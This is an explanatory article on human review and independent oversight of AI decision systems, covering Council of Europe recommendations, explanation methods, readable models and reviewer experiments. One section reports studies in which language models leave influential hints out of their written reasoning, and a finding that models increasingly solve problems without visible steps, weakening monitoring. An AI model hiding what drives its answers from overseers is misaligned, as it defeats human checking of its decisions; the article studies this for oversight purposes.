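# Human review and independent oversight of AI decisions too complex to check

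## The rule that AI decisions must stay open to human review

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a welfare payment, a loan or a job interview. These systems make mistakes, and the people harmed need somebody who can find and correct them. For example, a woman applies for housing benefit, and the benefits office's program gives her a fraud risk of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. A week later, she receives a letter of refusal. A caseworker can reopen her file but sees only the score. The company that sold the program can describe how it works in general, but perhaps not why it produced that score for her. A judge would have to get an explanation from one of them.

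In 2019 the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights proposed that nobody should use an AI system that is too complex for people to review, and that independent bodies should supervise the rest. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and its Commissioner is an independent official who visits countries, advises governments and reports on their treatment of people's rights. The Commissioner's *Human rights by design* (2023) recounts how the District Court of The Hague overturned a Dutch law in 2020 for violating the right to privacy. The law had allowed the government to use a risk model to pick out people it suspected of welfare fraud.

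### The basic terms

A *model* is the part of an AI system that calculates an output from information. Engineers usually fit its internal numbers, called weights, to a large set of past cases instead of writing its rules by hand, so the model carries over the patterns in those cases, including old prejudices. A *score* is a numerical output, such as the applicant's 0.83, and often stands for an estimated likelihood. It has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it, such as a rule that the office refuses every claim above 0.8.

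If the office's software sends out the refusal without meaningful human involvement, the refusal is an *automated decision*. If a caseworker looks at the score and then formally decides, the office is using the score as *decision support*. But a caseworker who approves hundreds of refusals a day without opening a file is not meaningfully involved, so those refusals are automated decisions too.

A *self-learning system* can change its own rules or weights while in use, which makes its past decisions harder to review. If the system scores an applicant in March and her complaint is heard in June, the version that scored her may no longer exist unless the office kept a copy.

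*Human review* means that a person checks a particular AI output or decision and has the power to change it. *Independent oversight* means supervision of an AI system by a body separate from those who build or use it. The caseworker who reopens the applicant's file and can reverse the refusal is doing human review. An inspector from another agency who asks how many of last year's refusals were wrong, and whether the wrong ones fell mostly on immigrants, is doing independent oversight.

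Two more terms matter for the Commissioner's rule. *Opacity* means that outsiders cannot tell how a system reached its output, whatever the cause. The developer may simply be keeping the details secret. *Complexity* is the cause of opacity that remains after full disclosure, because the model has too many interacting parts for a person to follow.

### A limit on systems and a design for supervision

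Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, published the rule on 14 May 2019 in *Unboxing artificial intelligence*, a Recommendation to national authorities. The Recommendation has ten steps. Among other things, she told states to carry out human rights impact assessments (structured studies, before and during use, of how a system may affect people's rights), consult the public, hold private companies to human rights standards and teach people about AI. The rule on review is in point 4, on transparency, and the plan for supervision is in point 5.

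In point 4, Mijatović wrote that no AI system should be "complex to the degree it does not allow for human review and scrutiny". She added that nobody should use a system that cannot meet appropriate standards of transparency and accountability. This limit applies to the system rather than the single decision, so a benefits office could not satisfy it by offering the applicant an appeal if the person hearing the appeal could not examine the score. As worded, the rule also makes no exception for accuracy. A fraud model that was more accurate than every caseworker would still fail if nobody could check it, and a critic could fairly object that the rule would then leave more people with wrong decisions.

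How strict the limit is depends on what counts as review, which the quoted words do not settle. If a reviewer must be able to follow the calculation from application to score, the limit rules out most large modern models, which have millions or billions of weights. If a reviewer only has to gather the facts again and check whether the refusal was right, almost every benefits system passes, because a competent caseworker can reassess a claim without looking at the model. But this looser reading works only where there is a right answer for a person to find, such as whether the applicant's rent receipts are genuine. A reviewer cannot find out whether she will commit fraud next year, and so has little basis beyond a hunch for disagreeing with a predictive score.

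Point 5 is about who should do the supervising. Mijatović proposed a combination of administrative, judicial, quasi-judicial and/or parliamentary bodies:

- An administrative body is a public agency with legal powers to inspect, give orders and often impose fines. Data protection authorities, which enforce the rules on personal data, are an example.
- A judicial body is a court, which settles disputes with binding judgments.
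- A quasi-judicial body sits outside the ordinary courts and decides or investigates complaints by legal standards. Tribunals belong here, and so do ombudsmen, the officials who look into complaints about public offices.
- A parliamentary body consists of elected members, usually in a committee, who can question ministers, hold inquiries and propose changes to the law.

The "and/or" lets each state choose its own mix. In every case, Mijatović wanted the bodies to be independent of the authorities and companies they supervise, and expert enough to understand the systems they examine. She wanted them to investigate and monitor systems, handle complaints from the people affected, and have the power to intervene. They should report to parliament, and their own decisions should be open to appeal. The benefit applicant would most obviously turn to the complaint procedure. Investigation matters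 more for people who never complain because they never find out that a model scored them.

Point 5 was probably modelled on a paragraph about state surveillance in the United Nations human rights office's August 2018 report on privacy, since the wording is very close. The UN office had called for a combination of administrative, judicial and/or parliamentary oversight by independent bodies with expertise and resources, which would investigate on their own initiative and whose decisions people could appeal. It also wanted the surveillance agencies to keep records and hand over all necessary information on request. Mijatović's version adds quasi-judicial bodies, complaints, the power to intervene and reports to parliament. Complaints suit AI decisions better than secret surveillance, because people who are refused a benefit are told so, while people under secret surveillance seldom know about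 it.

Work on surveillance also explains why oversight might need several kinds of body, since each kind has its own weakness. In 2014 the office of Navi Pillay, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that judges in several countries who had to approve or review digital surveillance were in effect "rubber-stamping" it, as reported in Scoop's *Pillay*. Parliaments are not a safe substitute for courts, because parliamentary committees may lack independence, according to the High Commissioner, whose view is repeated in UNODC's *Accountability oversight of intelligence gathering methods*. Pillay's office noted a growing interest in mixed models of oversight.

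Surveillance is still an imperfect template for AI. An intelligence agency knows why it tapped a phone, so the obstacle for its overseers is secrecy, and a power to demand documents does much to overcome it. A benefits office could hand over every document it has, including source code, and still not know why an applicant scored 0.83. The powers in point 5 address secrecy, and only the limit in point 4 addresses complexity, so the oversight design depends on that limit more than point 5 alone would suggest.

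A Recommendation from the Commissioner is non-binding advice, so no state breaks the law merely by ignoring it, and the applicant could not win a case by citing it alone. The limit and the oversight design are also separate claims, and a government could accept either without the other. It might set up excellent supervisory bodies to oversee systems that no one understands, or ban such systems but leave nobody in a position to notice when an office buys one. The case for the limit depends on what human reviewers can check, while the case for the oversight design depends on what information the supervisory bodies receive and what they can do with it.

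Both claims have since reappeared in the drafting of a treaty and in a UN report. Ó Fathaigh of the University of Amsterdam recorded that the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers set up a committee in September 2019 to examine a legal framework for AI. That work led to a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. During the drafting, the Commissioner asked in *AI instrument of the Council of Europe should be firmly based on human rights* for the treaty to include a right to human review of automated decisions. The UN human rights office published its own report in 2026. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office told states not to deploy certain systems where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks, and to provide independent oversight bodies and access to human review.

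### What states did after 2019

Four years later, Mijatović reviewed what governments had done. Her sources included an exchange in March 2023 with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures (human rights institutions, equality bodies and ombudsmen). She did not count systems or score countries, so her findings are judgments illustrated by examples. She found that states had acted on some of the steps, but not consistently. They often failed to enforce human rights law that already applied to AI, oversight was "sporadic", and public authorities tended to get involved too late to make much difference.

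Her examples show uneven progress among member states. The Netherlands, she reported, had become the first to require human rights impact assessments before public institutions use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Spain was setting up a dedicated supervisory agency. France and Finland had created ethics committees, which worried her because she sees ethical principles as vague, while human rights are legal obligations that a person can invoke. As far as she could tell, no member state had held a public consultation on the purchase or use of any specific AI system.

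Where states did have a supervisor, it was usually the data protection authority. This choice makes sense because these authorities already exist and can impose serious fines. The Dutch authority fined the country's Tax Administration €2.75 million in 2021 over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal, and €3.7 million in 2022 for unlawfully processing personal data in a fraud identification system over six years. But Mijatović thought that data protection authorities rarely have the human rights knowledge, technical expertise or legal mandate to deal with violations of other rights. Data protection law also does not apply when a system puts rights at risk without using personal data. And because states relied so heavily on these authorities, policymakers came to see AI as mainly a data protection matter.

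The follow-up has much more on secrecy than on complexity. Mijatović found that trade secrets were still keeping information from courts and supervisors, and she wanted them to have full access, including to datasets and source code. A court in Bologna had faced this problem in 2020 in a case about a food-delivery company. The judges found that the company's algorithm, which set the conditions for riders' access to work, discriminated indirectly, but they complained that the company had not disclosed the operating rules or how it calculated each rider's statistics. Disclosure would probably have helped those judges a good deal, but it helps less when the model itself is too complex for a reviewer to check.

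In 2019 she had said that nobody should use a system too complex to review. By 2023 her emphasis had shifted, and she stressed that an opaque process does not free the state from its duty to base decisions on lawful criteria and keep them "open to review". She also called it a misconception that AI is too inscrutable for people to control, and argued that supervising AI does not require understanding it in detail. The two positions are consistent only if an office stops using a system once the office cannot provide the review it owes. Some of her 2023 recommendations go in that direction. Public authorities should not buy or use a system if they lack the information for an effective impact assessment, including when the developer refuses to share it. Supervisors should be able to suspend a system after an established violation, and courts and regulators should be able to order the destruction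 of systems produced by unlawful data processing.

Her successor, Michael O'Flaherty, took the subject up again with twelve outside experts, most of them academics, at a meeting in Paris on 27 and 28 May 2025. He summarised the discussion in the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *The human line* (2025). The group explained why opacity matters to someone in the applicant's position. If no one can explain a decision, she may be unable to contest it and so may lose her right to an effective remedy, meaning a practical way to have the violation examined and put right. Many people are worse off still, because they do not know that AI was used on them. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, made a similar point in late 2026, warning that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

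Experts at the Paris meeting also observed that governments use AI on a large scale to detect benefit fraud but rarely to help people claim what they are due, so people in need become suspects by default. The harm often becomes apparent only once it is systemic. This is a particular problem for human review, because a caseworker who checks one refusal at a time may find each one defensible and miss the pattern across thousands.

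The May 2025 experts also warned that some people supervising AI systems in military operations trust the technology more than their own judgement, so critical decisions may go unchallenged. They offered no data on how common this deference is. If it is common, a state can give reviewers both the information and the authority to overrule a machine and still get no real review. O'Flaherty returned to military AI in November 2026, calling such systems often opaque and unpredictable, as Ancsy reported in *Európa Tanács* (2026).

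The mood on the law had changed since 2023. The European Union had passed its AI Act and the Council of Europe had its treaty, and the experts concluded that Europe's existing rules were sufficient. The hard part was now to interpret and apply them. O'Flaherty agreed in his own statement, calling the framework "robust". The experts were a small group, however, and the chairperson's summary of their views cites "recent research" on this point without naming any. Eight civil society organisations were less optimistic when O'Flaherty met them that November. According to the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Governing generative AI* (2026), they said that a lack of transparency was hindering human oversight and that authorities were enforcing the existing rules poorly. Equality bodies and other human rights structures were getting new oversight duties without the money or staff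 to match. The document carries a disclaimer that the views in it are the participants' and not necessarily the Commissioner's.

In March 2026 Commissioner O'Flaherty took up the complaint about resources himself, calling for adequate funding of oversight authorities. He also warned that plans to simplify Europe's digital rules "must not mean the removal of safeguards". The same month he wrote to the presidents of both chambers of the Italian parliament about setting up a national human rights institution, which Italy still lacked seven years after the Recommendation. He wanted the institution to have the power to oversee AI along with other human rights issues (Commissioner, 2026).

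## How complexity keeps a reviewer from checking a decision

An overseer with money, staff and the power to demand documents may still not be able to find out why a system refused a particular person. Whether more disclosure would help depends on why the system is opaque. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, outsiders' lack of technical skill, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning itself.

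If the company that sold the benefits office its fraud program handed over everything it has, that by itself would remove only the secrecy. A caseworker who cannot read code would be no better off, although the office could train her or hire somebody who can. That expert would still face the program's complexity, because the source code mostly describes how the program learned, while what it learned is in the weights.

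Some black boxes are merely secret. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant or prisoner will be arrested again. Experts designed it from questionnaires, and its maker keeps the formula secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin judges from the published documentation that people could understand COMPAS if the company released it. Ordering the company to disclose the formula would do much to help reviewers check the scores.

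Selbst and Barocas (2018) built on Burrell's scheme in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They point out that secrecy and the need for special knowledge are old problems, which a bank with a handwritten rulebook could also cause. In their view, machine learning is different because it produces some rules that are too complex for a person to follow and others that a person can follow but that make no intuitive sense.

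Selbst and Barocas name four properties that affect how hard a model is to follow. For example, a fraud score based on months of rent arrears is linear if each extra month adds the same number of points, and monotonic if extra arrears never lower the score. It is continuous if a small change in arrears cannot make the score jump. The fourth property, dimensionality, is the number of variables. As that number grows, people lose track of how the variables interact. The practical test is whether a person can work out in their head what the model would do with a given set of facts. Selbst and Barocas treat this as a minimum, because a person could do so and still have no idea why the rules are what they are.

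A fraud model might have a single rule, which adds 20 points if the applicant submitted the form between midnight and 5 a.m. Any caseworker could follow this rule without being able to tell whether it is a good one. Fraudsters may apply at night, or night-shift workers may apply then and the office used to investigate them more. Selbst and Barocas argue that nobody can settle this by examining the model more closely, and that a reviewer has to ask how the developers built it, what data they used and which alternatives they rejected. They also doubt that banning mere correlations would help, since the real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. A limit on complexity alone, such as the one the Commissioner proposed in 2019, would allow this rule.

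### What a reviewer needs

To check the refusal properly, a caseworker needs four things:

- The inputs, meaning every fact the system used about the applicant, as the office had it on the day.
- The rule, meaning the version of the model that produced the score and the threshold that the office attached to it.
- The reason why that rule led to this result for this applicant.
- The ability to reproduce the result by running the same inputs through the same version.

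To check a COMPAS score, a reviewer has to check more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculated that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. With exactly 130 entries and independent mistakes, the figure is about 73%. A reviewer also needs to know what the system left out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is, so judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

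The reason for a decision matters even when the decision looks right. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that was relying on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. A doctor who checked only whether the diagnoses were correct might not have noticed the problem until the hospital bought new equipment and the network began making errors.

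The size of the model strongly affects how many of the four a reviewer can get. Rudin reproduces a small model from earlier work, a five-line points table that predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Three lines each add a point for prior arrests of various kinds, one adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and one subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. Somebody released at 24 with no prior arrests scores 1, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. If they prove that the file has the wrong birth date and they were 25, the score falls to 0 and the risk to 26.9%. A reviewer or a defence lawyer can work all of this out on paper.

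A more typical model for this kind of data consists of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and the program adds up the numbers from all the trees. A model with 500 trees and 64 end points per tree contains 32,000 such numbers. If every tree has six questions, a reviewer working by hand would have to answer 3,000 questions and add 500 numbers. At ten seconds per question, this would take more than eight hours. She would get the same 0.83 as the computer but would still lack a usable reason, because rent arrears might come up in 200 of the trees with different cut-offs, and raise the score in some and lower it in others depending on the answers to other questions. With full disclosure, the office can supply the inputs, the rule and the reproduction, but not the reason.

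Language models, which produce text, are millions of times larger again. Young (2026) tested twelve of them in *Lie to Me*, the largest with 685 billion weights. That model uses 37 billion weights for every fragment of text it produces. A reviewer who checked one weight per second would need more than a thousand years per fragment. A single weight also means nothing on its own, whereas a question in a decision tree is about something, such as arrears. Even reproducing a model's output takes some care, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Young had to fix the settings that control this randomness to make the runs repeatable, and a benefits office would have to do the same and keep a record.

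### Explanations after the fact

Engineers often try to supply the missing reason with a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method produces afterward. One of the best-known methods, SHAP, divides a score among the inputs using Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint profit among partners according to what each contributed. Because a partner's contribution depends on who has already joined, the Shapley value averages that contribution over every order in which the partners could have joined.

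For a fraud score with two warning flags there are only two possible orders. Write $v(\varnothing)$ for the score with no flags, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ for the score with only the first or only the second flag, and $v(1,2)$ for the score with both. The first flag's share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

and the second flag's share is the same with the numbers 1 and 2 swapped. The shares always add up to the difference between the score with both flags and the score with none.

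Suppose the flags are a gap in the applicant's rent records and an address that she shares with another claimant. Two models score people from 0 to 100 as follows:

| Flags in the file | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Either one | 20 | 40 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

Under model A, the rent flag adds 10 points to a clean file and 50 points to a file that already has the address flag, an average of 30. Under model B, it adds 30 points in either case. The address flag works the same way. An applicant with both flags therefore gets the same explanation under either model: she started at 10, each flag added 30, and her score is 70.

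Suppose the office refuses everybody who scores above 35, and the applicant proves that the gap in her rent records was the office's filing error. Without that flag, model A gives her 20 and she gets her benefit, but model B gives her 40 and she is refused. A caseworker who saw only the two 30s could not tell whether her evidence changed the decision.

The calculation is correct. Model A's score depends mainly on the combination of flags, while model B adds the flags up, and the Shapley value splits the effect of the combination evenly between the flags. Some loss of information of this kind is unavoidable when an explanation is much shorter than the model. Twenty flags have 1,048,576 possible combinations, each of which could have its own score, but the explanation has only 20 numbers.

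Real cases are harder because some inputs can't be removed. While the software can consider a file without a flag, it can't consider an applicant without an age, so it has to fill in something, typically the ages of other people. The shares change depending on which people it uses. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) warn in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* that importance scores from post-hoc methods do not show what the model uses.

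Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and a reviewer does not know which one. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how it calculates them. In her example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in American data. A second model built to imitate it could do so well by predicting that black defendants will be arrested, although the original never used race. She believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias based on its own simplified model.

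Her argument is convincing for explanations of a whole model, but it does not cover every statement about a single decision. "Without the rent flag, this applicant would have scored 20" is short and exactly true of model A, and the office can confirm it by running the file again without the flag. A counterfactual explanation applies the same idea by giving a smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the outcome. Rudin's example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

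A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant with two flags information that the Shapley values left out. She would have passed under model A if either flag had been absent, but under model B only if both had been. She now knows whether it is worth looking for old rent receipts, and the caseworker knows which facts to check first.

A counterfactual explanation does not show why a shared address should count against anyone. Often any of several small changes would change the decision, and somebody has to choose which one to report. Under model A, the office could mention only the address flag, and the applicant might never learn that correcting her rent records would have been enough. Which change counts as smallest also depends on the person, as Rudin notes, since paying off $1,000 is easy for some people and impossible for others. The method also covers only facts that the model uses.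 If the applicant missed her rent because she was in hospital, and the model has no input for illness, the caseworker cannot learn from any counterfactual how much allowance to make for it.

### Models that people can read

Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes, at least for high-stakes decisions. Her best-known example, a direct competitor to COMPAS, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 130-odd inputs. Anyone can also see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and can object to it.

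A computer found those rules by searching for the list that minimised its error rate on past cases plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, each added rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are so many possible lists, and Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computing and expert work than black boxes. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed score can keep somebody in prison.

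Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that three rules can do as well as 130 inputs because outcomes are noisy. Two applicants may have identical files, yet one turns out to be a fraud and the other honest, and no model, however elaborate, can tell them apart. When much of the outcome is unpredictable in this way, many different models are about equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. An earlier review, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), gives the rule of thumb that if several very different methods perform about equally well on the same data, a simpler model may well match them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that there is "often no excuse" to go on using black boxes.

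The same theory implies that if many models are equally accurate overall, some of them may disagree about a particular applicant. If an office relies on a single model's score to refuse her, she could reasonably ask why it chose that model, and the office could not justify the choice by the model's accuracy.

The argument from noise does not extend to images and language. There is little noise in whether a picture shows a chair, so a complicated model can get much more right, and Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate there. Her argument applies to a benefits office that predicts fraud from a table of facts about applicants, but not to one that wants a machine to read their letters.

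The usual reply is that readable models, even where they are available, may be less accurate. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are of little use to policymakers, and call them "fool's gold". But they argue that in some settings, including parts of medicine, readable models are less accurate, and that it is better to acknowledge this openly. If a hospital misses more tumours because it chose a model its doctors can follow, its patients are not clearly better off.

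Recent evidence suggests that readable models usually lose little or no performance compared with black-box models on tables of data. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced a readable neural network that matched black-box models, including the popular decision-tree program XGBoost, on two datasets and scored slightly below XGBoost on three others. In a larger comparison of 386 evaluations in October 2026, Eisenberg and colleagues' readable method trailed a leading black-box model by 1.1 percentage points but beat CatBoost, another widely used tree program, in 266 evaluations. If a benefits office saw the same 1.1-point gap in its share of correct decisions, it would make about 1,100 extra mistakes per 100,000 claims, and reviewers would have to catch at least that many more errors to compensate.

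However, the readability of the October 2026 method is debatable. It starts with one set of points for everyone, then adjusts them for each person using similar past cases, so two applicants with the same arrears could get different points for them. The applicant could see exactly how many points her arrears contributed and check the sum. But a black-box model picks the similar cases, and Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the points do not explain that choice, so she might still not know why the program had compared her with those particular people.

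Other results are mixed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at yes-or-no tasks such as flagging fraud, so an office would have to try several before it could say that none was good enough. The paper compared these methods only with each other, but it cites an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy. Black boxes are also improving. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark built on 51 real-world tasks, found that newer neural networks equal or beat decision-tree programs on small and medium-sized tables. Both kinds of model are complicated, so this result does not refute Rudin, but a readable model that matched the best black box a few years ago may now be a little behind.

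A gap of a point or so on a benchmark may also disappear in practice. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers who could read the models spotted errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing those improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. For decisions based on a table of facts, then, it seems reasonable to make the office justify a black box rather than make critics justify a readable model. In 2018 Rudin suggested a modest requirement, that anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate the readable alternatives were. A supervisor would then at least know how much accuracy, if any, the office gained by using a model that is harder to review.

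### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, but they may have reached the answer on some other basis. A caseworker who asks one to assess a claim can read a page of sensible-looking notes about rent receipts and household income. Unlike a Shapley value, these notes come from the same model that produced the answer and are written before it, so they seem to offer a way to check the decision.

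Young tested this by giving twelve models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, for instance by playing on the models' tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and it depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates as much as 12.9 points apart, but the models differed by much more than that.

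Something similar could happen in a benefits office. A colleague has left a remark in the file that the applicant seems dishonest, and the model recommends refusal but discusses only rent receipts in its reasoning. The applicant is probably worse off than the caseworker, because she is likely to see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found that the models acknowledged the hint in their working in about 87.5% of cases but in their answers in only about 28.6%, so an office that deletes the working loses the more informative part of the record.

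Even complete and honest-looking reasoning can mislead a reader about which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) took models' written solutions to maths problems, restarted the model 50 times from each step, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that likelihood by more than ten percentage points. In one solution, the model twice remarked that it might have made an error, and the two remarks look equally important on the page. The first had no effect on the likelihood, but the second, about the position of a single point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

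The same researchers then asked other AI models to pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Special training helped a lot when the solution was wrong and much less when it was right. The experiment used fairly small models and maths problems, with AI judges instead of people, so it is only indirect evidence about caseworkers. But caseworkers probably wouldn't find this much easier with a contested benefit claim, where no one can look up the right answer.

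Some researchers reply that written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete, which seems right. If a model writes that it distrusts an applicant because of her surname, the reviewer has found something important. But a reviewer learns much less from reasoning that never mentions the surname, because the models in Young's experiment often left out what had influenced their answers.

Newer models may make the written record even less informative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models before release, reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). One of those properties is that models need to write things down to solve hard problems. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*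 by 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without written steps, earlier models could solve only problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. The institute is mainly concerned with AI agents that misbehave, not with benefit claims. But assessing a routine claim probably takes less than 40 minutes of hard thought, so such a model might not need to write down any of the reasoning that decides it.

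A reviewer can learn more by testing the model's reasoning than by reading it. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with their own accounts, describes a test in which the reviewer changes the factor given as decisive and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. If the model gave missing rent receipts as its reason for recommending refusal, the caseworker adds receipts to the file and runs it again. If the model still recommends refusal, the missing receipts were not decisive. A changed answer is weaker evidence, because the applicant's nationality may also have played a part, and the caseworker would have to vary that separately even though it never appeared in the reasoning. If the model picks its words partly at random, she would also have to run each version of the file many times.

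## What human reviewers do when they check AI decisions

A caseworker can have the whole file, the model and several ways to test it, and still approve a wrong refusal. To correct it, she has to notice the mistake, trust her own judgement enough to act on it, and be right. Policies that add a human reviewer assume the reviewer can do all this. Ben Green, who has run experiments on the subject, calls that "an uninterrogated assumption", as Wilson, Swana and colleagues recount in *Humanwashing* (2026).

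As Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), researchers had studied human oversight of automated systems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industry before the problem reached benefits offices. A central idea in this research is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Other researchers found an opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. Automation bias leads caseworkers to let wrong refusals through, while algorithm aversion may lead them to reverse correct decisions.

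### Experiments with risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people predict better when they can see a risk score. They recruited 554 Americans online and gave each one short profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released before trial. The participants estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or to miss a court date. While making their estimates, 304 participants also saw a score from a five-input decision-tree model that was about as accurate as COMPAS, and the other 250 did not. Green and Chen knew what each defendant had actually done after release, and they paid participants more for better estimates.

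One measure was the false positive rate, the share of defendants whom a participant rated as more likely than not to do something wrong but who did not. It was 17.7% for people without the score and 14.8% for people with it. Using the score alone would have given a rate of 10.1%. The score helped, but people who saw it lost more than half of the possible improvement by departing from it. Of the 156 participants who described their strategy, the ten who copied the score did best on average and the nine who ignored it did worst.

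The participants were also poor judges of when to trust the score. Their opinion of its accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 defendants, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse those predictions tended to be. Twenty-five cases are not many to judge a model by, but a reviewer who can't tell a reliable score from an unreliable one has little basis for choosing which scores to overrule.

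Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people with the formula

$$I = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

where $c$ is the average estimate of people who did not see the score, $t$ is the average estimate of people who did, and $r$ is the score itself. If people without the score estimate a risk of 40%, the score is 60%, and people who see it estimate 52%, its influence is 0.6. The actual average was 0.61.

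The score's influence depended partly on the defendant's race, which participants could see but the model did not use. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimate, it influenced them about equally for black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also went above the score in 30.0% of predictions about black defendants, compared with 22.0% for white ones.

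Green and Chen think double counting explains part of the gap. The score already included a defendant's previous convictions, but participants raised their estimates further when they saw those convictions in the profile, and black defendants had more of them on average. A caseworker could easily do the same with rent arrears that are already counted in the applicant's score of 0.83.

*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues that experiments like this one may reveal little about real courts, because online workers read only a few sentences about a case and have never had to decide one. The objection has some force here, since half of Green and Chen's participants finished within 12 minutes, including the tutorial and surveys, and so spent less than 30 seconds on each defendant. Judges also know more and have more at stake. But some caseworkers have little more time than the online workers did.

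A risk score can improve a reviewer's predictions without improving her decisions. Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that many government decisions require weighing risk against other goals. A judge who sees a risk score may think more about risk and less about the defendant's liberty.

### Whether it helps to show the reviewer the model

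An obvious way to help reviewers tell when a model is wrong is to give them a model they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula, which multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed number and added up the results. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, and the formula used either two features or eight. Every version predicted the same price for each apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

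The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group of 252 who saw no model. Each participant priced 12 apartments. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they were no more inclined than the others to follow it when it was right. People who could see a formula also corrected the two bad prices less than people who saw a black box.

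The researchers suspected information overload, meaning that people busy with the formula's numbers overlooked the odd bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This supports their explanation, but it shows only that the readable model was no longer worse than the black box.

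These results complicate Rudin's case for readable models. A defence lawyer can still use a points table to check one client's score, but the apartment experiments tested a different task, spotting an unusual case in a series. The participants were also laypeople paid a flat $2.50, so they gained nothing by being careful. An office would still be wise to choose the readable model for appeals and audits, but it should not expect its caseworkers to catch more mistakes just because they can see the formula.

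### Reviewers who know that the model discriminates

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

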